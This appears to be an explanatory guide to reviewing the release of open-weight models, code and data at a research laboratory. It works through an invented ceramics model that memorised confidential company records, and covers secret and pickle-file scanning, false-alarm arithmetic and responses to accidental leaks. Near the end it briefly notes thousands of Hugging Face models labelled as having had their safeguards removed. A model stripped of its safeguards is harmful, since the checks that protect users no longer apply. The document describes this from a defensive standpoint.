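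The reviewer also gives the model the first half of each of the company's 3,000 records and checks whether it completes the rest. The model reproduces 41 exactly. On 3,000 similar records that were not in its training data, it gets two right by chance. The group had left the company's records out of the dataset it planned to publish, but some of them can be recovered from the weights.

### Approval, refusal and appeal

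At CMS, the official responsible for the system signs to accept the risk. The invented laboratory gives the decision to the head of a different division, who gains nothing from the release. The division head can weigh risks and benefits but can't overrule a reviewer who finds that the release would break a law or a contract. A refusal must list the files, the rule and anything that would change the decision.

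The official refuses to approve the weights for release because publishing them would breach the confidentiality agreement. The group can appeal to the deputy director and two scientists from other divisions, who must answer within ten working days. These three could reverse a judgement about how dangerous the model is or how to apply the laboratory's own policy. But they have no authority to release the company's data, so an appeal would probably be pointless.

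Asking the company for permission is a better idea, but the company says no. The group can still publish whatever is left after removing the confidential data, because the invented laboratory treats such data as NNSA treats controlled unclassified information. The group publishes the code and the 57,000 records in March. It then goes back to the original open-weight model, not the rejected version, and trains a new model without the company's records. It publishes those weights in May, after the model reviewer has tested them. The new model is somewhat worse at predicting how furnace linings fail.

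### What the automated scans can show

The software reviewer starts with the scan reports. Secret scanners search files for passwords, keys and access tokens. The Department of Energy advises Genesis Mission teams to run them before a developer commits a file, and to use push protection, which blocks uploads that contain a recognisable secret. In the ceramics repository, the scanner finds a key to the group's online storage in a file deleted a year ago. The group revokes the key.

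The history also contains an early copy of the company's records. The scanner misses this copy because confidential firing temperatures are just numbers, without the recognisable format of a key. The software reviewer finds the records by looking through the old files, and the group publishes the code in a new repository with no history.

Developers also get secrets past the scanners. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that roughly 200,000 of these were exposed after GitHub turned on push protection by default. The figure doesn't show how many other secrets push protection blocked. Hugging Face scans every new or changed file as it arrives and emails the owner if it finds a working secret. If the repository is already public, the email comes after the exposure, so the laboratory has to scan the files itself before uploading them.

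Dependency scanners such as Trivy, Snyk and Dependabot look for packages with known flaws. They can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and a clean result today may be out of date next week. A program could also pass a scan and still give the wrong melting point, and the Energy Department warns teams not to treat the scanners as a test of data handling or scientific correctness.

Licence scanners look for licence texts in the code and its dependencies. Berkeley Lab advises its developers to avoid other people's proprietary code and code under "viral" licences such as the GNU GPL, which generally require anyone distributing a combined program to release it on the same terms. Using either kind of code can make a program difficult or impossible to distribute. A scanner can identify the GPL but can't tell whether the person who attached a licence had the right to. It also can't interpret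 the furnace company's agreement, which isn't in the repository.

The last scan checks for file formats that can run code. Pickle, the default format for weights in the PyTorch software, is one of them, so just loading a malicious file can let an attacker take over the computer. According to *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face shows users which outside functions a pickle file imports. Its *Third-party scanner* page notes that code inside a weights file isn't always malicious, so a scanner that flags all of it will raise false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that people downloading models still have "little to no protection", though the company was introducing its own scanner at the time.

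The group avoids most of this problem by saving its weights as safetensors, a format that can't execute code when loaded. But a release with safe weights can still include an unsafe script. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a `loader.py` file, which downloaded a program that stole data from Windows computers. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the number. The lack of a warning is also weak evidence that a file is safe, because a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation.

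None of these tools examines what the model has learned. Cable and Black, in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, point out that when a developer keeps the training data private, users have only a limited ability to find vulnerabilities in the model. They led open-source security work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal computer systems, when they wrote this. The final ceramics model is more open about its training data than most, because the group has published all the records it used for fine-tuning, but outsiders still can't see what the original developer trained the base model on.

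### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the laboratory combines the form and the scans into one screen, which decides which requests need a detailed review. It receives 1,000 requests, and 10 of them contain restricted material. The screen catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- restricted requests flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- harmless requests flagged: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
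- share of flags that are right: 9 ÷ 58.5 = 15 per cent
- reviewers' time, at six hours a flag: 58.5 × 6 = 351 hours

So the screen misses one restricted request, and about 50 of its roughly 59 flags are false alarms. Most flags are false even though the screen is fairly accurate, because harmless requests outnumber restricted ones by 99 to 1.

The number of staff the laboratory needs depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Only that rate changes in the next table. The table assumes that all 1,000 requests arrive within 12 weeks and that each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on them, or 360 hours over the 12 weeks.

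| Harmless requests flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 48% | 113 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 59 | 15% | 351 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 108 | 8% | 648 | 1.8 |

Cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent would free about two-thirds of one reviewer's time. Catching all ten restricted requests at the same false alarm rate would add only one flag and six hours of work. But a laboratory that makes its screen more sensitive usually gets more false alarms too.

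After twenty false alarms in a row, a reviewer may also read the next request less carefully. In its advice on AI agents, the Energy Department similarly tells teams to keep approval requests rare enough that people actually read them.

To be sure of finding the one restricted request that the screen missed, reviewers would have to examine all the unflagged requests in detail. That would take about 5,650 hours, or nearly 16 reviewers for the 12 weeks. A random check of 50 would take 300 hours and have only about a 5 per cent chance of including the missed request. The laboratory would learn more by adding test requests that contain fake secrets and counting how many the screen misses, although this would show only how well the screen catches the kinds of secret that staff thought to plant.

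All these rates are made up, so a real laboratory would have to start by counting its own requests and false alarms.

### Changes after the first release

Idaho National Laboratory's *A Guide for Authors of Software* (2017) requires approval before staff send even a pull request to an outside project. The lab's technology office can give broader approval when it expects regular contributions, so that developers don't have to file a disclosure for every bug fix. If developers change the core functions of a program already in use, they file a new record that refers to the original one. Idaho may have changed the details since 2017, but this is a sensible way to divide the work.

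The invented laboratory adapts it for the ceramics model:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bug fix or clearer documentation | A maintainer checks it and runs the scans |
| Pull request with a data file, a new licence or a link to other software | The authors fill in the short form again |
| New checkpoint (a later version of the weights) | The short form, and a repeat of the model reviewer's tests |
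| Added dataset | The short form, and a check of where the records came from |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A two-line pull request could make the training program download a restricted dataset from another server. A new checkpoint always needs testing, because reviewers can't read what changed in the weights.

Harmless changes can also add up. Suppose the group publishes a table of an experimental coating's ingredients in June, then adds tables of its failure temperatures in September, its particle sizes in December, and its pressure and heating schedule the following March. None of these tables is much use without the others, but a reader with all four would know how to make the coating. If the coating is on the US Munitions List, the complete recipe could count as technical data under the ITAR, and the group may need government approval to publish the last table.

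The same thing can happen with test scores. Suppose the laboratory reopens a review when a model's score on restricted materials rises by five points. If each checkpoint gains two points and the reviewer compares it only with the previous one, no checkpoint will trigger a review. The reviewer should compare each checkpoint with the last version that passed a full review. The third checkpoint would then be six points higher and trigger a new review. For datasets, the reviewer has to look at everything the group has published on the subject. That takes longer each time, so the laboratory does it once a year and whenever a new table completes a set of instructions.

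### When something goes out by mistake

One Friday evening, a member of the group uploads the wrong folder. It contains the rejected weights, the company's 3,000 records and a working storage key.

The key is the most urgent problem and the easiest to fix. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises developers to revoke or replace an exposed secret first, after which they may not need to remove it from the history. But revoking keys can be slow if nobody has practised. In May 2026, CISA learned that a contractor had put copies of the agency's build code and administrator credentials in a repository on a personal GitHub account, which had been public for almost six months. According to Krebs on Security's *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak* (2026), CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate the cloud keys and many of the other secrets.

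In its published account of the response, CISA says it took the repository offline, kept a copy to study and removed the contractor's access. It then replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, including those that hadn't leaked. CISA had no written plan for a leak on GitHub, so its staff had to write one during the emergency. CISA concluded from its logs that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own systems and that no customer or mission data got out.

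A researcher at GitGuardian, the security company that found the repository, told Krebs on Security that CISA had ignored nine automated alerts. GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account responsible for the leak, so these nine may have reached only the contractor. A release review wouldn't have helped, because the contractor never asked for one. CISA has since limited its users' ability to upload to public repositories.

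For the ceramics group, the company's records are harder to deal with than the key, because measurements can't be revoked the way a key can. The laboratory hides the repository and saves a copy as evidence. It then tells the company exactly which records were public and for how long, since the company may have to change its plans for a patent or a product. GitHub warns that even after a developer rewrites a repository's history, the data can survive in other people's copies, in cached pages and in pull requests. A colleague with an old copy can accidentally restore the data with two ordinary commands. Anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one and see exactly what the laboratory removed.

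On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update to its programming tool Claude Code, which exposed more than 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic withdrew the update, but a copy on GitHub already had 82,000 forks (copies under other accounts), according to The Hacker News (2026). Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source* reports that GitHub then applied Anthropic's takedown notice to about 8,100 repositories, including legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. A laboratory can guard against this kind of mistake by scanning the finished package as well as the source code.

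The rejected weights are the hardest to get back. Microsoft researchers made a similar mistake in April 2024 with a language model called WizardLM-2. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The researchers hadn't released a model for months and said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Microsoft deleted the model within hours, but Android Authority reports that people had already downloaded and reposted it. The invented laboratory could make such a mistake less likely by letting only the release office publish from its official accounts, and only after approval.

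People may also have changed the weights by the time the laboratory notices. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The laboratory can ask Hugging Face to delete the ceramics model and any copies it recognises, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. A modified copy under a new name may still reproduce some of the company's 41 records.
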